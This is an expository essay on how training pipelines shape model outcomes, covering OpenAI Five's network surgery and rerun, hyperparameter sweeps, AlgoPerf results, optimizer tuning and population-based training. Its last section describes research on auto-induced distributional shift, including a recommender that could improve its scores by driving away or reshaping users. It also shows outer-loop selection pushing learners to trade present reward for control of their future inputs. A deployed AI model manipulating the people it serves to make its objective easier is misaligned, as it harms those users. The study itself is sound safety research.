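OpenAI Five learned by reinforcement learning, which needs no fixed collection of examples. The program played against itself, and the update rule made actions more likely if they had earned more reward. The training data came from the game, so anyone who changes the game's rules also changes what the model learns from.

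### Carrying weights into a changed network

Valve, the game's maker, kept releasing new versions. The engineers also added heroes, items and observations (the inputs that describe the state of the game) one piece at a time, and the network grew from 43 million weights to 159 million. OpenAI (2018) said it usually trained each major revision from scratch. Changes came about every two weeks, so retraining each time would have cost too much. The engineers instead carried the old weights into each new network using a method they called surgery.

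The simplest kind of surgery changes the network but not its behaviour. If π is the old network, which turns an observation o into probabilities for each action, the new network π̂ must satisfy

π̂(o) = π(o) for every o

Suppose one part of the network computes a hidden value 2x from its input x and multiplies it by 3, giving 6x. To add a second hidden unit, the engineers give it a random incoming weight, say 0.7, and an outgoing weight of 0:

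z = 3(2x) + 0(0.7x) = 6x

The output is the same as before, but the new unit can still learn because the gradient for its outgoing weight is proportional to 0.7x. If both new weights were 0, both gradients would also be 0 and the unit would not learn. If both were random, the unit would add noise to the output. Berner and colleagues warn that such noise makes the model play badly and produces gradients large enough to destroy what it has learned.

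Engineers can add new observations in the same way, with weights of 0. This method doesn't work for the network's memory, a layer that feeds its output back into itself. When the engineers doubled the size of that layer in August 2018, they gave the new part small random weights, as large as they could be without noticeably reducing the model's skill.

Preserving the behaviour wasn't always enough. After surgery, the engineers kept the learning rate at 0 for several hours to let the optimizer's running averages adjust to the new network. Where they could, they also phased in new actions, from 0% of training games to 100%. If the model's skill fell, they went back and phased the action in more slowly. They once gave the model full control of "buyback", which revives a dead hero for a fee, without phasing it in. The model used it badly at first, then adapted its whole strategy to games in which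 everyone used it badly.

The team performed over twenty successful surgeries and many unsuccessful ones. If we draw the boundary around the algorithm, all these changes are perturbations, and the update rule alone could not have handled many of them, because a program cannot run with weight matrices of the wrong shape. If we draw it around the organisation, only Valve's new versions of the game come from outside.

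### What the rerun removed

The second model, Rerun, started from new random weights on 18 May 2019 and trained until 12 July. (The paper's main text gives the end date as 12 June, but the two-month duration it reports fits only the July date in the appendix.) When the engineers stopped the run, Rerun was winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving.

| | OpenAI Five | Rerun |
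|---|---|---|
| Period | 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019 | 18 May to 12 July 2019 |
| Compute, in petaflop/s-days | 770 ± 50 by the match with OG | 150 ± 5 |
| Weights | 43 million, rising to 159 million | 159 million |
| Timesteps in a batch | 0.98 to 3.15 million | 0.98 million |
| Average uses of each sample | 0.8 to 2.7 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Time on the final major game version | 17 days | the whole run |

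Rerun used about a fifth as many petaflop/s-days as OpenAI Five (one is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), and it went through no surgery. So once the engineers had the final recipe, a model could reach OpenAI Five's level without the ten-month history.

The runs also differed in other ways, so the four-fifths saving does not measure how much compute surgery added. OpenAI Five often used larger batches. In small tests of early training, a batch eight times as large made learning only about 2.5 times as fast, so reaching the same skill took roughly three times as much compute. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and OpenAI Five sometimes averaged that many uses per sample. During the original run, the engineers also tried many changes to settings and reversed some of them.

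Rerun's 98% win rate against OpenAI Five may be partly due to the game version. Rerun had trained on the final version throughout, while OpenAI Five had only 17 days to adapt to it.

There was also only one Rerun. Berner and colleagues rate skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. If wins follow a bell curve, a 98% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 20 points. Four small runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points. Those runs covered only early training, so they are a weak guide to how much full-sized runs vary. Still, the variation would have to be far larger for a lucky random seed to explain the result.

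Rerun also involved some human decisions. Its engineers scheduled changes to four settings, including a cut in the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value. They planned these changes in advance, so the changes belong to the recipe. The recipe also had a fault they had not planned for. The model's skill fell as it began to use Divine Rapier, a powerful item that a hero drops on dying and that enemies can pick up. When the team repeated the experiment with the item banned, the model's skill kept improving.

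The original run had coped with Divine Rapier, possibly because the engineers added the item after all five heroes had begun sharing their rewards equally. In Rerun, they added it before that point. Berner and colleagues suspect that handing such a valuable item from one hero to another made individual rewards too erratic to learn from. If so, the order of changes in the original run helped training, and the final code and settings did not capture it.

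OpenAI would have needed surgery even if it had known the perfect settings from the start, because it moved to the version of Dota 2 used in the OG match eight days before the match. A new two-month run would not have fitted into that time.

### Why the original run levelled off

OpenAI Five's skill levelled off below what Rerun reached. Its history may therefore have done lasting harm as well as being dispensable.

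The team discovered one small example of such harm by accident. Early on, the engineers had tried varying how much the heroes shared their rewards, with extra inputs to indicate which setting was in use. They soon dropped the idea, but surgery couldn't easily remove parts of a network, so 128 learned numbers remained in the model. Much later, a team member found that with all of them set to zero, the model won about 55% of games against the unmodified version. Training had not produced this improvement, probably because it had little effect on the reward, which counted things like collecting resources as well as winning.

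A broader possibility is plasticity loss, in which a network that has trained for a long time becomes worse at learning anything new. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, devised a test for it that resembles surgery. They freeze the later layers h of a network, then add two identical copies of those layers with new random weights, one trainable and one frozen:

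output = h(old, frozen) + h(new, trainable) − h(new, frozen)

The two new terms cancel at first, so the model behaves exactly as before, but it now has fresh weights to learn with. If its performance had plateaued and then improves, lost plasticity probably caused the plateau. In the Atari game Phoenix, the final score doubled. In Assault, the model had also stalled, but the new weights made no difference because the model had failed to discover an action it needed.

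OpenAI Five had been switched off for four years by the time this test appeared. The general evidence on plasticity loss is mixed. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that it is pervasive in on-policy methods, which include OpenAI Five's, when the task shifts during training. But *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn a series of tasks together, showed notably less plasticity loss over more than 10 billion steps than its team had expected from earlier work. Plasticity loss is a plausible explanation for OpenAI Five's plateau, but so are the system's leftover parts and its history of settings.

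### Finding a recipe and executing it

Berner and colleagues state that they could not have started with Rerun, because its code, game features and settings incorporated what they had learned from OpenAI Five.

Some of that knowledge was hard to get any other way. An item that matters only in expert play can't be tested on a beginner, and a new model would have needed weeks of training before the test could begin. With surgery, the engineers always had an expert model to test on. Their small test runs lasted about a week and reached skill levels of around 175, while the version that beat OG was at 254.

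The first run was an inefficient way to search for good settings, though. In the days before a tournament in August 2018, the engineers changed the learning rate so often that they later called the practice "designing skyscrapers", after the shape of the graph. OpenAI Five lost both its games there. The team concluded that human intuition under time pressure is a poor way to choose settings. Rerun also matched OpenAI Five without some of the later changes, such as the one that extended the model's time horizon for rewards from 360 to 840 seconds.

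Rerun doesn't show that OpenAI could have found the recipe without the first run, or that the search had to take ten months. If OpenAI had trained from scratch after each of twenty surgeries, at two months a time, the project would have taken 40 months, but Berner and colleagues admit that they would have made fewer changes in that case. They might also have learned most of the same lessons by training three or four models in succession, though nobody tried this.

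The distinction makes a large difference to how much compute is counted. OpenAI Five had used about 820 petaflop/s-days by the time it was switched off, and about 970 together with its rerun. The rerun, which executed the final recipe, accounts for 15% of that total. For SmolLM3, which Hugging Face restarted from scratch after the seeding error, *What training a world-class LLM looks like* reports that experiments and debugging took over 160,000 processor-hours, more than half as many as the final run. Hugging Face complains that published reports show only what worked, so every decision looks obvious in hindsight.

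### Later runs that come close

No language-model project in 2025 or 2026 appears to have published a full comparison like OpenAI's. The Marin project could have published one for Marin 32B, its openly developed model with 32 billion weights. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), the training run recovered almost automatically when the cloud service reclaimed machines. But Marin's retrospective describes loss spikes that persisted despite tighter clipping, skipped steps, a rebuilt optimizer state and the Muon update rule.

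After 80,000 steps and 2.68 trillion tokens, the Marin team added query-key normalization and continued training from the same weights. Unlike OpenAI's surgery, this immediately changed the network's behaviour, and the loss jumped. The loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, and the spikes disappeared. Marin explained in an earlier post that the team had never planned to start again, and at worst would have discarded the altered run.

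The choice looks right in terms of tokens alone, since the recovery used less than 1% of the tokens that a fresh start would have discarded. But the retrospective doesn't include a run with the normalization from the first step. Such a run might have produced a better model, as Rerun did, or a similar one.

The Marin team repeated the last sixth of its model's training. The first attempt used a poor method of shuffling the data and accidentally included test questions from a mathematics benchmark. The team went back to step 160,000 and ran the same 32,000 steps with better shuffling and different mathematics text. The average score on 19 benchmarks rose from 63.0 to 65.2. The second attempt also included a mid-course change, since the engineers added Python code to the data partway through.

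He, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *JustRL*, used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train a model with 1.5 billion weights in a single stage with fixed settings. It averaged 54.87% on nine benchmarks, against 53.08% for ProRL-V2, which started from the same model and went through nine stages with changing settings. JustRL used about half as much compute, assuming that ProRL-V2 discarded half of its generated answers. Adding a penalty for long answers, a common refinement, lowered JustRL's score on one benchmark from 55% to 50%.

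This is evidence that a simple recipe can match a complicated one, but JustRL isn't a controlled rerun of ProRL-V2, because the recipes differ in several ways at once. He and colleagues say they cannot isolate which parts matter. Their fixed settings came from common practice, and they took their training problems and answer checker from an earlier project called DAPO. JustRL's smooth run therefore also depended on a search, most of which other teams had already done.

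## Seeds and hyperparameter sweeps

JustRL's team borrowed settings that other teams had found by trial. Engineers usually look for such settings with a sweep, which is a simple outer loop:

1. Train N models that differ in their seeds, their hyperparameters or both.
2. Score each finished model on validation data.
3. Keep the best model, or use its settings for a larger run.

A sweep succeeds by discarding runs that diverge, not by repairing them. If each run fails independently with probability p, at least one of N runs succeeds with probability 1 − p^N. When 70% of runs fail, five runs give an 83% chance of at least one success. Under the algorithm boundary, these are five systems, most of which miss the target set. If a program selects the run, the pipeline boundary makes them one system that usually reaches the target set.

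### Why the winner's score is too high

Validation data is a finite sample, so a model's score depends partly on luck. Write the score as q + e, where q is the model's true accuracy and e is the luck. Suppose both vary between runs along bell curves, with standard deviations σ(q) and σ(e), and that the average accuracy is μ. Then

expected best score = μ + c(N) √(σ(q)² + σ(e)²)

expected true accuracy of the winner = μ + c(N) σ(q)² / √(σ(q)² + σ(e)²)

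Here c(N) is how far the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve lies above the mean, on average. For example, let μ be 80%, σ(q) 0.3 points and σ(e) 0.4 points:

| Runs | c(N) | Expected best score | Winner's expected true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.00% | 80.00% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 80.28% | 80.10% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 80.58% | 80.21% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 80.93% | 80.34% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 81.25% | 80.45% |

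The best of 100 runs seems to be 1.25 points better than average, but only 0.45 points of that is a gain in true accuracy. The first four extra runs add 0.21 points of that gain, and the next 95 add the other 0.24.

How much of the gain is real depends on the model. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT, an early language model from Google. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of one task. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80% between runs, but the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was only 0.21%. The top 15% of seeds by validation score were 0.09% better than average on the test data. The formula above predicts almost exactly this gain, if validation scores vary as much as test scores. For the larger model, the two standard deviations were 2.24%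 and 2.08%, so most of the difference between its seeds was real and picking a good seed was worthwhile.

A hyperparameter sweep has a second source of luck, because the winning settings may have had a lucky seed. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, ran 800 trials on each of eight training tasks, then repeated the best trial for each task with 20 new seeds. On all eight tasks, the median repeat was worse than the original. On one speech-recognition task, the share of words the model got wrong rose from 11.40% to 11.62%. The difference was small every time, so the winning scores were due mostly to the settings and only slightly to the seeds.

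### What a new seed changes

*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) separates the effects of two things that a seed controls, the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the data. Its 2,100 fine-tuning runs of BERT on four tasks differed only in these two factors, which mattered about equally. Some starting weights did well on several tasks, which would be unlikely if their success were only luck in the validation sample.

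Seeds can have a much larger effect on examples unlike the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary MNLI examples, accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. They also tested the models on pairs of sentences that differ only in having the subject and object swapped. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, but a model that mostly checks for shared words will conclude that it does. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% across runs.

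All 100 runs started from the same pretrained weights, apart from the final layer. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues, who found that the models relying on grammar and those relying on shared words lie in separate basins of the loss. A "basin" here is a region of weight space within which one can move without the loss rising much, not a basin of attraction.

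So whether fine-tuning BERT is robust to the seed depends on the target set. Every seed reaches a target of about 84% on MNLI, but many may miss one that also includes handling swapped sentences. A sweep that keeps the highest MNLI score gives little basis for choosing between them, since the scores differ by only 1.2 points. Scoring the runs on swapped sentences would favour different models without changing the loss or the update rule. But like the supervisor with a separate validation loss, the sweep could choose only among states that training reached, and no run got more than about two-thirds of the swapped sentences right.

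Seeds seem to matter less when a model trains from scratch on a large amount of text. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pretraining runs to an existing family of language models, making ten seeds at each of five sizes. It compares the models' task performance, internal representations and weight changes during training, and concludes that training is largely stable, "with some exceptions". Ten seeds are enough to show that stability is typical, but they can easily miss a rare failure. If one run in 20 went wrong, ten runs would all succeed about 60% of the time. The seed can also determine the outcome when training conditions are poor, as it did with noisy data in the divergence experiments.

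### What AlgoPerf counts as the training algorithm

No one can run AdamW without choosing a learning rate, but researchers often compare update rules as though each were a complete method. Dahl and colleagues therefore treat the tuning procedure as part of the algorithm. They designed AlgoPerf, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons runs. Competing algorithms train the same models on the same hardware, and the score depends on how quickly each model reaches a fixed level of performance on held-out data.

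As a rule of thumb, anything that can apply to a generic task counts as part of the algorithm. Entrants control the update rule, its starting state, the selection of data and the batch size. They may also adjust the strength of a model's existing regularization, such as dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They must not change the network's design, add new ways of altering the training examples or speed up the underlying software.

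This line does not match the boundaries used here. AlgoPerf puts data selection and tuning inside the algorithm, as the pipeline boundary does, but leaves the task's loss function outside, although entrants may add a general penalty to it. This makes sense for a competition, because a submission that could redefine success would be impossible to compare with the others. The organisers therefore fix the parts that could most directly retarget training.

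The rules also let entrants build in one group of settings for all tasks, even if they found it through a compute-heavy search on their own machines. That search isn't counted, which Dahl and colleagues accept if the settings work on new tasks. Entrants may not write a program that identifies a particular task from the shapes of its weight matrices and looks up the best settings for it.

There are two tracks, which differ in whether tuning time counts towards the result. In the external-tuning track, entrants specify a range for each hyperparameter, and the organisers sample several combinations for each task. Only the time of the fastest successful trial counts. The original plan was 20 trials, but the first competition used five. The organisers repeated this process five times with new seeds and took the median time, which reduces the effect of a single lucky trial. In the self-tuning track,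 each repetition has one run, and any time the program spends trying out settings counts. To compensate, self-tuning entries in the first competition had three times as long to reach the target.

The person who chooses the range for a sweep does a substantial piece of the tuning, even when a program samples the settings. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW over a narrow range of settings and over a broad range that contained it. With 20 trials, the narrow range did better on all eight tasks. On one image-recognition task, the median error was 23.3% with the narrow range and 24.3% with the broad one.

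### Results of the first competition

The first competition drew 18 entries from ten teams. Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that Distributed Shampoo won the external-tuning track. Shampoo multiplies the gradients by matrices, so it can account for how weights interact, whereas AdamW rescales each weight's gradient separately. Shampoo trained models about 28% faster on average than the baseline, NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW.

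Schedule-Free AdamW won the self-tuning track and was the only entry in that track to beat the baseline, by about 8%. Most training recipes lower the learning rate on a schedule, so someone has to decide in advance how long the run will be. Schedule-Free AdamW keeps a running average of the weights instead, which removes that decision. Users don't have to set anything because its developers chose one learning rate and other settings for all the tasks.

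Shampoo was about 24% faster than Schedule-Free AdamW on the seven tasks that both winners completed, but its recorded time leaves out four of its five trials. Even if those four stopped as soon as the fastest one finished, Shampoo would use roughly four times as much machine time as Schedule-Free AdamW. Which method is faster therefore depends on whether the machine time of the other four trials is counted.

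The lecture slides *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?* (2026) discount Shampoo's win because it involved "heavy task-specific" tuning. That criticism is only partly fair. Shampoo got the best of five settings on each task, but so did NAdamW, and both had to use the same search range on every task. The comparison supports the claim that Shampoo beats NAdamW when each gets five trials, but it is weaker evidence about Shampoo with settings copied from another project.

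No entry in either track reached the target on every task. Three entries, including Shampoo, reached it on the image-recognition network ResNet-50 with at least one seed, but missed it too often for the result to count as a success. Scoring the whole competition took about 49,240 hours on machines with eight GPUs each.

### One update rule, many scores

The second round tested 13 self-tuning entries on nine tasks, which now included a language model. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) reports that an updated Schedule-Free AdamW came first, reaching six of the nine targets.

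AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW, officially placed second. But its developers had set the slow average to phase in over 500,000 steps, and the tasks lasted only about 8,000 to 113,000. The average therefore had little effect, and the entry was effectively a well-tuned AdamW. A version that phased the average in properly came twelfth. It would be wrong to credit the entry's success to its update rule, because the setting that helped it kept the new part of the rule from working.

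Two entries used Muon, the update rule to which Kimi K2 added clipping, but one scored 0.28 and the other 0.42. Moving to a different software framework added 0.012, dividing the calculations among the GPUs added 0.017, and changing the hyperparameters added 0.109. These amounts depend on the order of the changes, since dividing the calculations added 0.040 when the better hyperparameters were already in place. In either order, the hyperparameters account for most of the improvement.

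The 2026 team tried 100 combinations of settings for each of four methods to measure how much tuning each task needs. A score of 1 means reaching the target in exactly the time allowed, and 2 means reaching it in half that time. The team estimated the time for some runs that didn't reach the target.

| Method | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task | Share kept by the single setting | Combinations that scored 0.2 or less |
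|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 0.99 | 1.51 | 65.5% | 70% |
| DiLoCo | 0.79 | 1.28 | 61.4% | 1% |
| Muon | 0.93 | 1.97 | 47.0% | 71% |
| AdEMAMix | 0.58 | 1.40 | 41.5% | 85% |

Muon is the best method when it can be tuned for each task, and NAdamW is the best when all tasks must share one setting. With five or fewer random trials, DiLoCo does best. It runs AdamW in an inner loop and uses a second rule to combine the steps. Its best runs are slower, but it almost never fails. In Flint's terms, it has the widest basin if we count the hyperparameters as part of the starting state.

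The shares in the table are probably a little low. The third column takes the best of 100 results separately for each task, so it includes more luck than the second.

The ranking also depends on the definition of success. Muon's better entry finished sixth, but it moved up to first when the team made every target 12% easier. It had often come close to the original targets but failed to reach them in time.

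### New update rules against a tuned baseline

If tuning helps this much, a researcher can make a new update rule look good by comparing it with a poorly tuned AdamW. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that this had happened repeatedly. Several papers on new rules had taken their AdamW settings from GPT-3, including a learning rate of 0.0006. On a model with about 100 million weights, changing the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, the same speed-up that many of those papers had claimed for their new rules.

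Suppose AdamW with the old learning rate needs 2 billion tokens to reach some loss, while a new rule needs 1 billion. The rule appears to double training speed. But if AdamW with a better learning rate needs 1.1 billion tokens, the rule is only 1.1 times as fast, and the remaining factor of about 1.8 came from tuning the new rule more carefully than AdamW.

Wen and colleagues tuned 11 methods the same way. They varied one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no further change helped. For AdamW on one small model, a longer warmup lowered the loss from 3.298 to 3.282, and a smaller batch lowered it to 3.263. After this tuning, no method was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The advantage shrank as models grew, to about 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion weights.

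Using the same settings for every method would have made the comparison unfair. AdamW worked best with a weight decay (the pull towards zero) of about 0.1, while a rule called Lion needed about 0.6. The differences between good methods are also small enough for one mistake to hide them. For example, another rule, Soap, lost its lead over a competitor when its learning rate was twice the best value.

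Some of the speedup can still be credited to the update rules. The rules that multiply gradients by matrices, including Muon and Soap, were consistently faster than the others on models with up to 520 million weights. It is unclear whether this holds for larger models. Wen and colleagues' fitted curves put Muon slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion weights, but that is nearly six times the size of the largest model they trained. Semenov and colleagues ranked Muon below a rule called Mars, which Muon had beaten in Wen and colleagues' tests. Wen and colleagues attribute this mostly to the other study's smaller batches, so even careful sweeps can disagree if they keep different settings fixed.

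### Methods that take over some of the tuning

One way to avoid a sweep on a large model is to tune small ones and extrapolate. Wen and colleagues fitted a formula for each hyperparameter h whose best value changed with scale:

h(N, D) = α N^(−A) D^(−B) + β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other four letters are constants fitted to 12 combinations of model size and amount of data. To check the formula, the team ran a full sweep for AdamW at 1.2 billion weights. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best in the sweep, a difference the team would have ignored during tuning. However, the largest model in the fit was less than half that size, so the check tested only a fairly short extrapolation.

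Many settings don't need a formula, because one value works at every size. The team had to adjust the learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, but only the learning rate for Muon. The small sweeps are still necessary, and people choose which settings to include and what kind of curve to fit.

Another approach learns the learning rate during the run. *Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2017) applies gradient descent to the learning rate itself, reviving an idea from 1998. The chain rule shows how the loss after a step depends on η. In the version given in *Online Architecture Search for Compressed Sensing based on Hypergradient Descent* (2026), the update is

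η(new) = η(old) + γ ∇L(w(t)) · ∇L(w(t−1))

The rule raises the learning rate η when two consecutive gradients point the same way, because the steps have been too small, and lowers it when they point in opposite directions, because the last step overshot. Unlike the halving supervisor, it can correct a learning rate that is too low as well as one that is too high.

The rule has its own setting, γ. Take the earlier loss 5x², starting from x = 1 with η = 0.3, which is too high. The first step goes to −2, the two gradients are 10 and −20, and their product is −200. What happens next depends on γ:

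- At 0.0001, η falls over several steps and settles near 0.114, and x converges to 0.
- At 0.0005, x ends up switching between 2 and −2 forever.
- At 0.001, η drops to 0.1 and the next step happens to land exactly on 0.
- At 0.002, η becomes negative, the next step goes uphill, and the run diverges.

Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, respond by learning γ through gradient descent too, then the setting that controls γ, and so on. They report that the setting at the top level matters much less as more levels are added. A person still has to choose that setting, but the choice is easier. *Provable and Practical Online Learning Rate Adaptation with Hypergradient Descent* (2025) claims the first rigorous account of when the basic method converges.

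So far, these approaches haven't made tuning unnecessary. In the 2026 AlgoPerf results, the learning rate was one of the two most important settings for every method in the sweep, and the best values on one task sometimes didn't overlap with the best values on another, so no fixed learning rate could be ideal for both. A program could adjust its settings during training, as population-based training does, or a person could run another sweep.

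### Compute spent on experiments

A published loss curve usually covers only the final run. Experiments took up a large share of the processor time used for SmolLM3, even though its team started from a proven recipe. Companies that develop new recipes appear to devote an even larger share to experiments. The research institute Epoch AI examined OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs were a small part of each company's spending on research and development compute.

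The OpenAI estimate is for 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports that OpenAI spent $3 billion on compute for training and $1 billion on compute for research, the latter spread over several years. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for the models OpenAI released, leaving out the smaller test runs that prepared for them, and concluded that most of the money went to research and experiments. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, but that figure covers every use of compute and doesn't show the current share for experiments.

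Spending also overstates how much computation the experiments use. Processors sit idle between small runs, and some jobs crash or need debugging, whereas engineers keep the hardware busy during a final run. Sweeps also account for only part of this money, which pays for tests of new network designs and ideas that never reach a final run as well.

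## Population-based training as an outer optimizer

Population-based training repeatedly selects among runs during training, whereas a sweep selects only after its runs have finished. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind introduced the method in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017).

### How the algorithm works

Each member of the population has its own weights and hyperparameters. The members train in parallel, and each repeats the same cycle:

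1. It takes a number of ordinary training steps with its current hyperparameters.
2. It measures its score, then writes the score and a checkpoint to storage that the other members can read.
3. If it has trained for long enough since its last turn, it compares its score with the rest. A member in the bottom 20% picks one from the top 20% at random and copies its weights and hyperparameters.
4. After copying, it multiplies each hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2 at random and resumes training.

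At the end, the program returns the weights with the highest score. This is one of several versions the team tried. The score can differ from the training loss, and it doesn't need a gradient because the program only compares scores.

The earlier example, with training loss x² and validation loss (x − 1)², shows the effect. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − 2η. Suppose four members each take two steps per round, and then the member with the highest validation loss copies the one with the lowest. In both rounds, the random draw multiplies the copied η by 0.8.

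| Member | Starting x and η | x after round 1 | Validation loss | x after round 2 | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.66 |
| B | 3, 0.1 | 1.92 | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.05 |
| C | −1, 0.25 | −0.25 | 1.56 | −0.06 | 1.13 |
| D | 3, 1.1 | 4.32 | 11.02 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

After round 1, D copies A, so it starts round 2 at x = 0.75 with η = 0.2. D had been diverging, because gradient descent on x² needs η below 1 to converge. After round 2, C copies B and moves to x = 1.23 with η = 0.08. Copying takes a run that started at −1 past 0, which descent never does, so the checkpoint-keeping supervisor could not help such a run.

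Just before C copied B, C had the lowest training loss of the four members, at 0.004, and B had the highest, at 1.51. The program therefore replaced the best member with the worst, as measured by the training loss that each member's update rule is meant to reduce.

Training can also continue after the population loses a member. If A's machine had failed permanently after round 1, D would have continued from A's weights and B would have trained as before.

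### Results in 2017 and 2026

In one of the original experiments, 32 translation models trained on their usual loss for 400,000 steps. Selection could happen every 2,000 steps and used BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one. The best model scored 22.65 on the test text, against 22.30 for a baseline whose settings came from extensive hand tuning and automated search. The gain was larger on the text used for selection, at 0.52 points instead of 0.35. Part of that larger gain was probably luck, as with the winner of a sweep.

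Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to language models in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-weight model on logic puzzles whose answers a program can check. They compared a population of eight with eight independent runs using the same compute, starting once from carefully tuned settings and once from plausible but poor ones. The table gives accuracy on test puzzles over the last fifth of training.

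| | Tuned settings | Poor settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs, average | 75.40% | 40.87% |
| Independent runs, best by validation score | 78.00% | 45.86% |
| Population that copies but never changes settings, average | 77.73% | 70.07% |
| Full population, average | 77.59% | 76.40% |
| Full population, best by validation score | 78.12% | 76.74% |

With poor settings, the independent runs improved at first and then lost their gains. The population kept improving, and its median learning rate fell to about a quarter of the starting value. Most of the population's advantage over the independent runs came from copying, and changing the settings added another six points.

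With tuned settings, the method helps much less. The best of eight independent runs gets 78.00%, almost the same as the population's best. On the harder test set of AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the independent run with the best validation score beat its counterpart in the population, 68.35% to 64.24%, although the population's average was higher.

If a member crashes or produces no new score for two and a half hours, Xu and colleagues' program also makes it copy another member or change its settings.

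### Members with one target and a population with another

As with a sweep, the pipeline boundary turns eight separate systems into one, but this one can also repair its members during training. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes this as a form of bilevel optimisation, in which an inner process adjusts weights by gradient steps while an outer process selects and adapts hyperparameters. Unlike the slow loop in Ashby's ultrastable system, which changed only the settings, the outer process here also overwrites the weights, so it more directly influences where training ends up.

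That influence depends on how attempts are scored. When Xu and colleagues trained on AppWorld, an attempt that passed three of a task's four checks earned a reward of 0.75 for the gradient update but counted as a failure in selection. Copying therefore favoured members that completed whole tasks, even though gradient steps also rewarded partial success.

The outer loop also changed what the members learned from, by switching them between two reinforcement learning objectives and altering the mix of puzzles. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018) describes an earlier case. Agents learned to play a video game from internal rewards, and population-based training adjusted those rewards to help the agents win matches.

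An outer loop can raise the score without improving the weights. Xu and colleagues let theirs adjust the evaluation temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are during testing. To measure the effect, they repeated the experiment with a fixed temperature on a mixed set of mathematics, programming and other tasks. The population averaged 58.60%, compared with 60.57% when the temperature could change and 49.28% for independent runs, so most of the gain did not come from adjusting the temperature.

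### A learner built to ignore the future

Sometimes the score depends on things that a model's own outputs can change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies this problem, using the term in its title for a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning its users' tastes, but also by driving away users who are hard to predict or by making everyone's tastes more predictable.

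Changing the users increases later reward, so designers may try to rule out this second route by using a learner that maximizes only its present reward. Krueger and colleagues devised two small tests of whether this precaution works.

The main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own past self. Its reward depends on what it does now and what it did one step earlier:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
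|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward at the current step, but cooperating raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2.

The agent has a single adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting. Its update rule, REINFORCE, makes rewarded actions more likely and here gives future rewards zero weight. An agent that ignores the future should learn to defect, so the agent fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

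In the second test, the learner predicts two random quantities that both average zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best guess at any one step is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second quantity, the first will have no randomness at the next step. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss now and removes the first quantity's variance from the next loss. A learner fails to the extent that it accepts a higher loss now to reduce the next one.

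Without an outer loop, the learners in both tests almost never failed. The team then added population-based training to tune the learning rate, with 10, 100 or 1,000 learners and various intervals (the number of training steps between selections). Each learner's score was its reward, or its negative loss, at the last step of each interval. Large populations often failed, especially with short intervals, although the reward and the inner update rule had not changed.

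### Why selection favours cooperation

One reason is that selection can depend on effects that span several steps. With an interval of ten steps, the reward at the tenth step depends partly on what the agent did at the ninth, so a habit of cooperating can improve the score. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with a second copy of REINFORCE that maximised the total reward over each interval. The replacement produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.

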